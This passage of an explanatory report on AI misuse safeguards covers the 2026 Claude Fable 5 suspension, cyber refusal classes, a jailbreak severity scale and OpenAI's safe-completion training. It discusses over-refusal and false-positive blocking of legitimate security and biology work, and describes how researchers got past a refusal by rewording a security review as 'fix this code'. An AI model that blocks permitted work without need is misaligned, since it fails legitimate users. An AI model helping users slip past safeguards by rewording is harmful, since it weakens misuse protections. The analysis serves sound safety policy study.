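For example, an attacker who makes 10 requests a day needs 20 days to make 200. If the red team's results suggest that evading the safeguards would take 40 more days, his chance of success on day 60 is the same as it would have been on day 20 without them. The safeguards reduce risk because many attackers will have given up by then.

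Suppose, for illustration, that there are 100 attempts a year and each success causes $1 billion in damage. Without the assistant, the average chance of success is 0.1%, so the expected damage is $100 million a year. An unprotected assistant raises the chance to 1% and the expected damage to $1 billion, while a protected one raises them to 0.2% and $200 million. The safeguards therefore cut the added risk from $900 million to $100 million a year. The developer then has to decide whether $100 million is below the limit it has set, and that limit depends on a judgement about acceptable harm, not on the equations.

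The estimate can go out of date overnight if somebody publishes a jailbreak that works on every request. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer therefore keeps testing after release and corrects any dangerous trend within a month, restricting access if necessary. In their simulation, risk took three months to cross the limit after such a jailbreak appeared, so a response within a month was fast enough. The one-month deadline and the simulation's settings are both illustrative.

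The paper describes its uplift model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters. It says some of the model's assumptions are false, though a developer can choose each one to err on the side of caution. One assumption is that attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards. The case also covers only novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks on an attempt, so it doesn't apply to states or well-funded criminal groups. The paper acknowledges that such a case is difficult to make where a few requests can do significant harm, or where the harm comes too quickly for the developer to respond.

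Phishing has both of these features, since one request can produce the email and the victim may click on it the same afternoon. The method suits slow, technically difficult projects such as developing a weapon, where a 40-day delay may be decisive. It can also account for defences elsewhere. For example, screening chemical orders would lower the chance of success with or without the assistant, and better emergency care would reduce the damage, so a developer could compare these measures with its own safeguards in the same units. However, the calculation omits the other half of the tradeoff, the chemists and biologists whose legitimate work the safeguards block.

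## A request to fix code: the June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5

Phishing is hard to judge because the malicious link is never in the model's input. The request disputed in June 2026, however, was fully recorded. Researchers at Amazon had asked a model to fix some code and had its answers. The US government considered the result serious enough to restrict two models. Anthropic, which makes them, called it borderline, and a prominent security expert called it ordinary defensive work.

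### From release to shutdown

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's launch announcement described Mythos 5 as the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. Fable 5 passed certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (training another model on its answers) to a less capable model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

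Despite Fable 5's safeguards, Amazon's researchers soon found a way to make it identify software vulnerabilities, the flaws attackers use to break into programs. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that their finding reached the Trump administration partly through a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both models. The order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's description, quoted in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. It was an export control, and US rules count giving technology to a foreigner as an export even if that person lives in the United States.

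Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Even with such a check, the order would have been a poor way to separate misuse from legitimate use, because it would have cut off a security team in France but not a criminal with an American passport.

On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 became available worldwide again on 1 July. An executive order of 2 June had set up a framework for voluntary federal oversight, but developers and officials had no agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak must be before a government should act. Just Security criticised the intervention as ad hoc and called it further evidence that the US needs a more stable regulatory system.

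### Three readings of the same behaviour

The most detailed public account of Amazon's work comes from Katie Moussouris, who founded the company Luta Security and helped write the international standards for disclosing vulnerabilities. Anthropic had privately sent her the report and asked for her opinion. She says in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Claude Opus, another Anthropic model, for a security review, and Fable 5 declined. They then changed the request to "fix this code", which worked, and converted the output by hand, in several steps, into scripts for testing the patches.

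Anthropic describes part of the output differently, saying that in one case the model produced code demonstrating how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Both descriptions could fit the same script. A tester often checks a patch by attempting the attack and confirming that it now fails, and the same script succeeds when run on the unpatched program.

The government's reasoning is known mostly second-hand. According to Anthropic, officials believed they had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. An open letter against the order says the government justified it by unique uplift, meaning that Fable 5 gave attackers capabilities they could not get from other models. The underlying worry, Kahn explains, was that an attacker could use a request to fix code to find weak points in code he wanted to attack, since the model had to find flaws before it could fix them.

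Officials had some reason for alarm. A safeguard had refused a direct request and then let through a three-word version of it, so other simple rewordings might also work. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Two days before the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had pointed to Mythos as the "emblematic example" of the threat from the most advanced models. If Fable 5's safeguards were weak, the public had access to much of that ability.

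Politics may also have influenced the order. Kahn relays an anonymous source's suggestion, first reported by Axios, that Anthropic angered the White House by consulting Moussouris, whom the administration regarded as a political opponent. If that is right, the order's severity is weaker evidence of how dangerous officials thought the behaviour was.

Anthropic thought the technique had reached only a borderline case. Its safeguards deliberately block some tasks that are unlikely to be dangerous, and the researchers had got one of these through. Anthropic accepted that this was a bypass but called the work involved routine and defensive. It also objected to recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users over "a narrow potential jailbreak".

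Moussouris denies that it was a bypass. Defenders routinely find flaws, fix them and test the fixes, and she thinks the prompts worked because they were requests for this work. She compares the order with a 2013 change to the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls. The change's wording on "intrusion software" was so broad that it also covered vulnerability disclosure and coordinated defence. She was in the US expert group that spent years negotiating exemptions. Willison (2026) quotes a report in which she says that Anthropic was not paying her.

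About 100 security professionals signed the open letter organised by Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook. They agreed with Anthropic that the order was a mistake but disagreed with it about what the company's strongest model could do. The signatories wrote that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks". Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is uniquely good at them and that Fable 5 is safe because its safeguards restrict that ability. If the signatories are right, the safeguards matter much less, because attackers already have the ability from other sources.

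The record can support all three readings. A safeguard failed to stop something Anthropic had set it to stop, weaker models could do the same thing, and defenders do it every day. Which of these facts matter depends on how misuse is defined, and in June nobody had published a definition precise enough to settle the question.

### The comparison with weaker models, and the repair

Anthropic's main evidence was that other models could produce the same results. Three less capable models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model Anthropic tested could produce the one demonstration of an exploit. There were at least eight, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model.

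These results suggest that an attacker who wanted those particular answers gained little or nothing by using Fable 5. But Amazon's test code contained known and planted flaws that weaker models could also find, so the test can't show whether the same request would have brought out the stronger model's full ability on harder code. Finding out would require using the technique on code with flaws that only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, but it did not report a test of this kind. It also did not report how often the weaker models succeeded or what each attempt cost, and both matter to an attacker with thousands of files to search.

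Anthropic nevertheless trained a new safety classifier to stop the reported behaviour. The classifier blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases, and in a very small fraction of cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. This is favourable evidence from the department that had issued the order, but it was reported by Anthropic, which had the most to gain from it.

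Moussouris had predicted that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would only weaken the model for defence. She was right that it would weaken the model, since Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Whether she was right that the behaviour cannot be fixed depends on what counts as a fix. A 99% block rate for one known technique is little evidence of how well the classifier will block the next rewording. Anthropic also did not give the false positive rate, and, as the phishing calculation showed, a catch rate cannot justify a classifier without it.

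Since the repair, when Fable 5's classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Opus 4.8 is one of the models that could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration, so someone who repeats Amazon's experiment may get much the same help unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards intervene. This arrangement makes sense if the purpose is to withhold only the help that Fable 5 can add beyond what Opus 4.8 offers. It also makes false positives less harmful, since a programmer with a harmless request still gets an answer, though perhaps a weaker one.

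### Four classes of cyber request

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a detailed list of what its cyber classifiers should and should not stop. The list sorts requests into four classes, mainly by how much the requested activity helps attackers compared with defenders.

| Class | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, evading antivirus software | block everything |
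| High-risk dual use | penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | finding flaws that other models or tools can already find, scanning public systems | allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | debugging, repairing simple or known flaws, installing patches, analysing malware | allow, apart from mistakes |

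The prohibited class includes some techniques that Anthropic says defenders regularly use, such as slipping past antivirus software to see whether an alarm sounds. Anthropic blocks them anyway because they can do great harm and often appear in real attacks. Since it judges the average use of a technique instead of the individual request, a defender with a good reason gets the same refusal as a criminal.

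High-risk dual use covers work in which professionals imitate attackers. In a penetration test, for example, a network's owner pays someone to break in and report how they did it. Anthropic says that such work differs from a real attack in who is doing it and with what authorisation. Its classifiers cannot establish either fact, so it planned to block all of it until it could better restrict access to users it knows to be legitimate. The model is no substitute for such checks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, 5.1, reports that the model accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 did.

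The idea of basing refusals on the activity predates Anthropic's list. In February, *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) argued that basing them on the content of a request resolves inconsistencies in how leading models behave. Anthropic's list also takes other models into account when classifying the search for vulnerabilities. Searching for flaws that widely available models can find is low-risk, and searching for flaws they cannot find is high-risk. Anthropic reasons that defenders should hurry to repair a flaw that anyone can find, so blocking the search would mainly hurt them. A flaw that only Fable 5 can find would give an attacker something new.

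This rule is hard to apply in advance to a request such as "Fix this code." The request is benign if the code contains only simple or already identified flaws. It is low-risk dual use if the code contains an unreported flaw that rival models would also find, and high-risk dual use if only Fable 5 would find it. The wording is the same in all three cases, so nobody knows which class applies until a model has examined the code. Even then, a classifier that detects the flaw in the answer can only estimate whether another company's model would have found it.

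Exploits are treated differently. Anthropic blocks their automatic generation, and the list classes exploit development as high-risk regardless of what other models can do. Read literally, this covers the demonstration in Amazon's report, although all the other models that Anthropic tested could produce it. So the list does not fully support describing Amazon's result as routine defensive work. That description fits the patches and the search for flaws better than the exploit.

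The list also leaves out some things that most people would call misuse, including cheating in games, theft from cryptocurrency wallets, and fraud that involves no malware or other link to cybersecurity. For example, it prohibits a phishing email that delivers malware but not one that persuades a pensioner to make a bank transfer, which other safeguards may or may not cover. Anthropic wrote the list for one set of classifiers, so it is not the company's whole definition of misuse.

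### The safety margin

To let fewer harmful requests through, Anthropic sets its classifiers to also block requests that are probably benign but close to dangerous. It calls this range of requests the safety margin. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier release, knowing that the extra refusals would frustrate users.

The margin also protects against jailbreaks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier scores how dangerous a request looks from 0 to 100, and that real danger begins at 70. The provider blocks everything from 40 upwards, so the margin runs from 40 to 70. A user then finds a rewording that makes any request look 20 points safer. A request that drops from 55 to 35 now gets through, but it was never very dangerous. A dangerous request that drops from 80 to 60 is still blocked. Without the margin, the provider would block only requests scoring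 70 or more, and the reworded dangerous request would get through.

In this example, a rewording must lower a request's score by more than 30 points before anything dangerous gets through. Real jailbreaks don't lower every score by the same amount, so Anthropic sorts them by the kinds of requests they get through. A minor jailbreak works on requests in the margin, or sometimes on ambiguous requests just beyond it. A narrow harmful jailbreak obtains one specific kind of dangerous help, and a universal jailbreak obtains a wide range of it. Anthropic classed all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by 30 June as minor and said that nobody had yet discovered a universal one.

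The June dispute showed a drawback of a large margin. Users can't tell from a refusal whether a request was dangerous or merely close to the threshold. Anyone who gets around the refusal has evidence that the safeguard failed, but not that the failure matters. A wider margin also means that people can find and report more harmless bypasses. That month a jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got past Fable 5 on cyber and chemistry topics, and the company disputed this too, as VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reported.

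### Scoring how serious a jailbreak is

Anthropic published its list with a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which it had worked on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, or CJS, runs from 0 (informational) through low, medium and high to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes.

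Capability gain is how far the technique takes an attacker beyond the tools and information he already has. The highest score, 4, is for expert-level output, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if misused. Output that mixes good answers with bad ones scores lower, because the attacker then needs expertise to tell them apart. Breadth is the number of targets or tasks the same technique works on, and a technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.

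The other two axes concern how soon the jailbreak could cause real harm. Ease of weaponisation is high when someone who knows the technique needs little effort or prompting skill to turn it into a working attack. Discoverability is highest for a technique that is already public, and 0 for one that took months of specialist work or that a trusted researcher has kept confidential. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a level in between, for techniques that standard red-teaming would find.

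The assessor adds the four scores, and the total determines the level. With one exception, the rule is

level = band(G + B + W + D)

where G is capability gain, B breadth, W ease of weaponisation and D discoverability, and "band" converts the total into one of the levels. The exception is that if G is 0, scoring stops and the level is CJS-0, whatever the other scores would have been.

Adding the scores is reasonable if each extra point multiplies the danger, as on a logarithmic scale. A technique that helps ten times as much and works on ten times as many targets could do about a hundred times the harm. Zero gain needs its own rule because a jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing new is harmless however well known it is, yet its other scores could still add up to a positive total. Zero discoverability rightly has no such rule, because a secret technique can leak.

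The sum can still understate some dangers. Suppose a narrow, unreliable technique, known to one person, makes a model reveal an unknown flaw in software that runs on millions of computers. The technique would score low for breadth, ease and discoverability, but that one answer could be disastrous. Under the draft, assessors can therefore raise the calculated level but not lower it. The draft lists this case as a reason to raise the level, along with jailbreaks that will take a long time to fix and those that become worse when combined with others.

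This one-way rule stops a company from lowering a bad score after the calculation. It gives less protection than it seems to, because the score also depends on judgements made before the calculation. If the company that built the model decides that capability gain is 0, the scoring ends there and no floor applies. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models in June was in effect an argument for a score at or near 0. An outside body could repeat that comparison only if it had access to the models and the details of the jailbreak.

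Anthropic intends to use the scale to decide how fast to respond. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks, it promises to start deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity. It also opened a programme for researchers to submit cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 for review.

### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in the widely used logging library Log4j. It let an attacker make a program download and run code from a server the attacker controlled. According to IBM's *What is the Log4j vulnerability?*, researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba discovered it on 24 November 2021, when no patch existed. It immediately received 10 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the standard severity scale for software flaws.

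Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell at two different times. In December 2021, assuming no other tool or model can find the flaw, the jailbreak gives an attacker something valuable and gets a higher level. Today, the model does the same thing, but the flaw is public and every scanner detects it. Capability gain is therefore 0, the scoring stops, and the jailbreak is CJS-0 even if it is public and takes no skill to use.

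The present-day score applies to a technique that finds Log4Shell but nothing harder to detect. If the same technique also makes the model find flaws that no scanner detects, its capability gain is above 0. An assessor who looks only at the example in a researcher's report could give 0 to a technique that should score much higher. Anthropic's June comparison has this weakness because it covered only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report.

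FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) has base metrics for the qualities of a software flaw that stay constant over time and across users' environments. Separate groups of metrics cover threats and local circumstances, which change. Assessors can therefore compare the base scores of flaws from different years. The CJS scale instead combines the properties of a jailbreak with the state of the competition in a single level, so a CJS-3 from 2026 and a CJS-3 from 2028 may describe very different abilities. Assessors could avoid much of this confusion by recording the date and the tools they used for comparison next to each level.

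0DIN, a bug-bounty programme for AI models, rates jailbreaks from 0 to 10 and gives higher scores to techniques that work on more models. In its *Jailbreak Evaluation*, the share of tested vendors whose models a technique affects makes up 25% of the score, and the share of tested models another 15%, so a technique that works on every model earns 4 points for reach alone. Anthropic's CJS scale does almost the opposite, lowering the score, possibly to 0, if other models give the same help. Moussouris says that every capable model will fix code on request, so Amazon's technique could score well on 0DIN's measures of reach and 0 on Anthropic's scale. 0DIN measures how widespread a weakness is, while Anthropic measures how much one model's weakness adds to the danger. Both are worth knowing, but readers can't tell which one a headline is referring to when it calls a jailbreak "severe".

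### Is a definition based on uplift stable?

A definition based on uplift is designed to change over time, which is mostly an advantage when deciding what to block. A provider that kept refusing to look for Log4Shell would annoy defenders without hindering any attacker who has a scanner. The drawback is that other companies decide when the definition changes.

Suppose software flaws range in difficulty from 1 to 10, and widely available models can find flaws up to level 5. Company A releases a model that can reach level 7 but blocks the public from using it to find flaws at levels 6 and 7. Company B then releases a model that reaches level 7 without any block. By A's definition, searching for flaws at levels 6 and 7 is now low-risk, so A can allow it, even though A's model and the damage an attacker could do with such a flaw haven't changed. The provider with the weakest safeguards in effect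 sets the rule for everyone who uses this definition.

A's decision may still be sensible, since attackers can go to B anyway. But the reasoning fails if both companies release their models without a block on the same day. Each can say that its own model adds nothing because the other's is available, although together they have given attackers two new levels. A baseline from before both releases would show the increase. Anthropic measures capability gain against the tools available at the time of assessment, which is the right comparison for one jailbreak but can miss the combined effect of several companies' releases.

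Institutions that use the same definition can also disagree in good faith about the baseline on a single day, because they have to decide which models count as widely available, how much skill to assume in the user, and whether to test the models with or without their safeguards. A weak model may find a flaw when an expert points it at the right function, but miss it in a million lines of code. In June, Anthropic compared models, while the signatories of the open letter relied on their own experience with them. Any comparison the government made is not public.

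The definition also varies somewhat between users. A novice with a public scanner may not know what to do with its results, so a jailbreak that explains a known attack could help him a great deal without helping an expert at all. The CJS scale gives its highest capability scores to output that is useful to experts. Mitchell notes that a large saving in expertise, time or resources also counts, so help to a novice could qualify, but the assessor still has to decide whose abilities to use as the starting point. Clymer and colleagues made that choice explicit by limiting their safety case to novices with less than $30,000.

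Part of Anthropic's scheme avoids these problems, because ransomware stays on the prohibited list even if every model can write it. That is right for a definition of misuse, since a criminal who extorts money from a hospital is misusing his model whether or not another would have worked as well. An attack through Log4Shell on an unpatched server also harms its owner as much now as it did in 2021, although a jailbreak that reveals the flaw is now CJS-0. Uplift measures how much a safeguard on one model can achieve. It works well for deciding which requests to block and which jailbreaks to repair first, but it cannot determine whether a use is misuse.

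### Criticism of the scale, and later revisions

*Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, published by the newsletter Resilient Cyber, is sympathetic to the draft but objects mainly that its four axes omit the setting in which the model works. The same jailbreak is a much smaller problem in a customer-service chatbot than in an agent that can change a company's live systems without supervision. The article calls for a rating that accounts for what the model can reach and what it can do on its own. This criticism is fair if customers use the scale to decide how worried to be, but it matters less for Anthropic's purpose of comparing jailbreaks of a model that attackers can use from anywhere.

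The article also draws a lesson from software security, where companies and the US government for years used severity scores to decide which flaws to repair first. It cites research finding that choosing by severity score alone worked no better than choosing at random, because the score did not show whether anybody was exploiting a flaw. A federal directive has since replaced the score with a method that accounts for more of the circumstances. A jailbreak scale could fail in the same way if a regulator made CJS-3 an automatic trigger for suspending a model. Even so, a crude trigger known in advance would have given Anthropic more warning than it had on 12 June.

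Resilient Cyber would also prefer that an independent body own the scale, because companies that rate jailbreaks of their own models have a conflict of interest. It suggests a body such as OWASP, a software security foundation that is developing its own scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The newsletter's author discloses that he is a founding member of that project. Representatives of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are also founding members, so moving the scale there would reduce the companies' influence without removing it.

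The author encountered the safety margin himself while preparing the article. When he asked Fable 5 for recent literature on jailbreaks, the classifier routed his request to Opus 4.8. This was probably a false positive, because Anthropic lists high-level descriptions of cyber activity as benign.

Anthropic appears not to have revised the scale since the July draft, but it has moved the boundaries that the classifiers enforce. According to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), in August it reduced how many biology requests Fable 5 blocked by about 85%, but continued to block dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a margin of very likely benign material, like the one in cybersecurity.

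Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September with a larger change for cybersecurity. According to Anthropic, it allows all users to look for vulnerabilities in source code, as Opus 5 already did. In Amazon's test, Fable 5 had refused a request to review code for security issues. Within three months, Anthropic allowed that request on a model with stronger cyber abilities. Better rival models or complaints from defenders could explain the change. Anthropic also widened the safety margin because of the model's greater abilities, but adjusted the classifiers to produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch. It reported no evidence of a critical jailbreak.

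The number of blocks fell again with Fable 5.2 in November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that early tests recorded about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than with Fable 5.1, and that Anthropic considers the safeguards equally robust. If the safeguards are equally robust and users were making similar requests, at least that share of the earlier cybersecurity blocks added no protection. Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing and exploit generation. Organisations that need them can apply for Mythos through a verification programme, which can check their authorisation in a way a classifier cannot.

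## Judging the answer instead of the user's intent: OpenAI's safe-completion training

Anthropic's cyber classifiers run beside the model, so they can block an answer but cannot rewrite it. A developer can also train the model to give an answer that helps honest users but leaves out the details a criminal would need. OpenAI calls this safe completion and introduced it with GPT-5 in August 2025. It had trained its earlier models either to comply or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend.

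### Two wordings of one question

OpenAI announced safe-completion training in the post *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, which begins with a user asking how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display. The user may be preparing for the Fourth of July, doing a school project or building a bomb.

The paper behind the post, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), tests a more technical version of the question on o3, an OpenAI model that had gone through refusal training. The researchers first asked for the electrical set-up needed to ignite a small amount of pyrogen, a material common in fireworks, from a distance. The request read like an engineering exercise, and o3 answered in full, with calculations and a list of parts. When they asked for the same information in a message that began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance",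 o3 replied in one sentence that it couldn't help.

At least one of these responses must be wrong, because o3 should not have given the information to the first user if it is dangerous, and had no reason to withhold it from the second if it is harmless. An attacker who is refused can get the answer by rewording the request to sound more like an engineer's.

The result comes from refusal training, which rewards a model for choosing correctly between complying and refusing. Often the only evidence of intent is the user's wording, so the model learns which wordings go with refusals. It learns much less about what makes an answer dangerous, because the training never requires it to write a safer one.

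A developer who discovers such a leak can add more refusals to the training data, but the model may then refuse harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, a problem called over-refusal. This is hard to fix when every training question is labelled either "comply" or "refuse", because a general answer to a virology question, without laboratory instructions, would be wrong under either label. The developer has to choose between a model that refuses too many virology questions and one that answers some of them in too much detail.

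Researchers had tried to soften this choice by changing the weight of harmlessness against helpfulness, or by requiring training to keep unsafe output below a limit. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a later and more modest method, keeps the boundary between the requests a model refuses and those it answers, and tries to make the response more explanatory and constructive. That might have improved o3's one-sentence refusal, but it would not have stopped o3 from answering the other wording in full.

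### How the training works

Safe-completion training has two stages. It builds on deliberative alignment, the method OpenAI used to teach o1 and o3 to reason about its written policies. OpenAI first assigns each safety-related prompt to a category, such as illicit wrongdoing or privacy. Each category has a specification that defines which answers are safe.

In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the new model learns from examples of good reasoning and good answers. To make an example, OpenAI gives a reasoning model the user's prompt and the specification, and tells it to consult the specification before answering. Another model, which also has the specification, discards unsafe answers. OpenAI then removes the specification from the prompt and trains the new model to produce the same reasoning and answer.

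The examples show three kinds of response. The model answers a harmless question completely. If the policy restricts the content but does not ban it, the model gives general guidance without operational detail. If it cannot safely answer even part of the question, it refuses, briefly explains why and suggests something else it can do.

The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Two reward models score each answer from 0 to 1. One gives a safety score, s, for how well the answer follows the policy. The other gives a helpfulness score, h, which can be high because the answer does what the user asked or because it offers useful alternatives and a well-reasoned refusal. The reward is

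r = h × s

An answer that scores 0 for safety therefore earns nothing, however helpful it is. With invented scores, five possible answers to a dual-use question might earn these rewards:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| complete, dangerous instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| refusal without explanation | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| refusal with useful alternatives | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
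| general overview | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| overview plus a few borderline details | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

The overview scores six times as high as the bare refusal, so training encourages safe ways to help. The last row is less reassuring because, when the two scores are multiplied, extra helpfulness can make up for a mild violation, even though Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as maximising helpfulness while strictly adhering to the safety policy. Whether this happens depends on how steeply the safety score falls near the boundary.

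GPT-5 answered the engineering version of the pyrogen question very differently from o3. It declined to give the figures, saying they could enable harmful use. It referred the user to fire-safety standards, the manufacturer's data sheet and a licensed pyrotechnician, and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers or a circuit model with symbols in place of numbers.

This is closer to a refusal with alternatives than to a partial answer. An honest hobbyist gets less from GPT-5 than from o3. A malicious user who can find the data sheet and fill in the symbols can still do the calculation, though he has to know more and do more of the work himself.

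### What the experiments found

Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one with refusal training and one with safe completions, and kept everything else the same. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. Those two models differ in design, training data and general ability, so safety training can explain only part of the difference between them.

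The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, two-thirds of them about illicit activity. Each model answered every prompt four times. An automatic grader sorted the prompts by apparent intent, marked each answer as safe or unsafe under OpenAI's policy, and rated the helpfulness of the safe answers from 1 to 4.

| Apparent intent | Controlled pair: safety | Controlled pair: helpfulness of safe answers | GPT-5 Thinking against o3: safety |
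|---|---|---|---|
| benign | similar | small gain | higher |
| dual-use | higher | small gain | 9 percentage points higher |
| malicious | similar | gain of more than 1 point | 10 percentage points higher |

The controlled comparison is the better evidence, and it supports the main claim that the new training made answers to dual-use questions safer without making the safe ones less helpful. The large gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts is less meaningful than it looks. A bare refusal scores 1 point and an answer that offers only safety advice or support scores 2, so a model can gain a point by adding advice or support to a refusal. Helpfulness improved only slightly on dual-use questions, where honest users have the most to gain.

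In the controlled pair, safety also fell slightly on malicious prompts about illicit activity. The paper attributes this to extra failures that were probably less severe. That would fit a reward that tolerates mild violations, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

Another grader, which was not given OpenAI's policy, rated the severity of the unsafe answers by how bad the harm could be and how likely it was. A smaller share of failures were of moderate or high severity in the models trained on safe completions. That share can also fall if a model produces more trivial failures and the same number of serious ones. OpenAI therefore repeated the analysis over all answers, safe and unsafe, and again found a shift towards less severe harm.

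On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers were of moderate or high severity, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Some of the prompts only looked dangerous, which let the researchers check for over-refusal. In the controlled pair, safe-completion training left safety unchanged and raised helpfulness by about half a point, so much of GPT-5 Thinking's better safety in biology may come from its other improvements.

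Human reviewers reached similar conclusions. Three to five of them compared each pair of answers, across 2,000 prompts, without knowing which model had written which. For the controlled pair of models, they rated 90% of the safe-completion answers and 87% of the refusal-trained answers as safe. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained answer more helpful in 30%, and called the rest ties. The reviewers used their own judgement instead of OpenAI's policy, so their ratings are a useful check on the automatic grader. But OpenAI recruited them for their record on office-type knowledge work, and a reviewer with no training in virology may not notice a sentence that would help someone make a weapon.

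All of these tests graded one answer at a time, so they did not cover attackers who ask for information piece by piece. A safe answer to a dual-use question could help such an attacker by showing which parts to ask about next.

### Someone still has to decide which details are dangerous

Safe-completion training judges the model's answer instead of the user's intent, so the policy has to set the standard for answers. OpenAI rewrote its policy on illicit wrongdoing to do this. Under the old policy, the model had to refuse prompts that sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing, or that closely resembled such requests. The new test is whether an answer provides "meaningful facilitation", meaning that it would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. Step-by-step guidance, troubleshooting, sensitive data and ideas for carrying out a crime can all count. A user who asks how car thieves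 work may therefore get a broad overview of well-known methods but no instructions.

The training can only be as good as these specifications. If the people who write them overlook a dangerous detail, the safety model will score answers that include it as fully safe, and the helpfulness model may then reward the new model for supplying it. Refusal training protects against this mistake more crudely, because a model that refuses a whole topic also withholds the details the writers overlooked.

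Withholding detail also works better in some subjects than in others. A biology teacher can explain how viruses enter cells without giving a laboratory protocol, but a programmer who asks a model to "fix this code", as in the June 2026 dispute, needs the exact repair.

OpenAI still considers intent in some cases. If a user clearly says that he wants to blow up a building, the policy requires the model to refuse even general information that it would give to anybody else. This rule rarely affects honest users, since few of them announce such a plan, but it stops only attackers careless enough to do so. Intent was also hard to label in the experiments. Yuan and colleagues say that people could disagree about how to classify a prompt such as "exploit this buffer overflow", which asks for an attack on a common type of software flaw, and that their grader tended to label such prompts malicious.

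### One answer for a thousand senders

Anthropic describes how it wants its Claude models to behave in a document it calls a constitution. Because Claude usually cannot verify who is writing, the constitution suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message and asking which response would be best across all of them. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one sender in a thousand, or in a million, would use the answer to hurt people. Others are fine to answer even if most senders mean harm, because the answer would do little damage or a lot of good.

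Suppose 1,000 people ask which household cleaning products are dangerous to mix, and 600 of them want to cause trouble. Suppose also that a full answer gives each of the 400 honest people 10 units of benefit by helping them avoid an accident. It adds only 1 unit of harm for each of the others, who could have read the warning on the bottle. The net benefit of answering is then 400 × 10 − 600 × 1, or 3,400 units.

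Another 1,000 people ask which changes would make a particular virus spread more easily between humans. Of these, 999 are students and researchers, who would each gain 100 units from a full answer. The other wants to start an epidemic, and a full answer would increase the expected harm from him by 1,000,000 units. Answering all of them in full would therefore cause a net loss of 900,100 units (99,900 − 1,000,000). With these values, a full answer would be worthwhile only if fewer than about one sender in 10,000 were malicious.

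A general answer may do better than either extreme. In this example, an overview of how viruses adapt to new hosts is worth 60 units to each honest sender and adds 1,000 units of harm when the malicious one receives it. For the cleaning products, a vague warning is worth 2 units to each honest sender and adds half a unit of harm for each of the others.

| Question | Honest senders | Malicious senders | Full answer | General answer | Refusal |
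|---|---|---|---|---|---|
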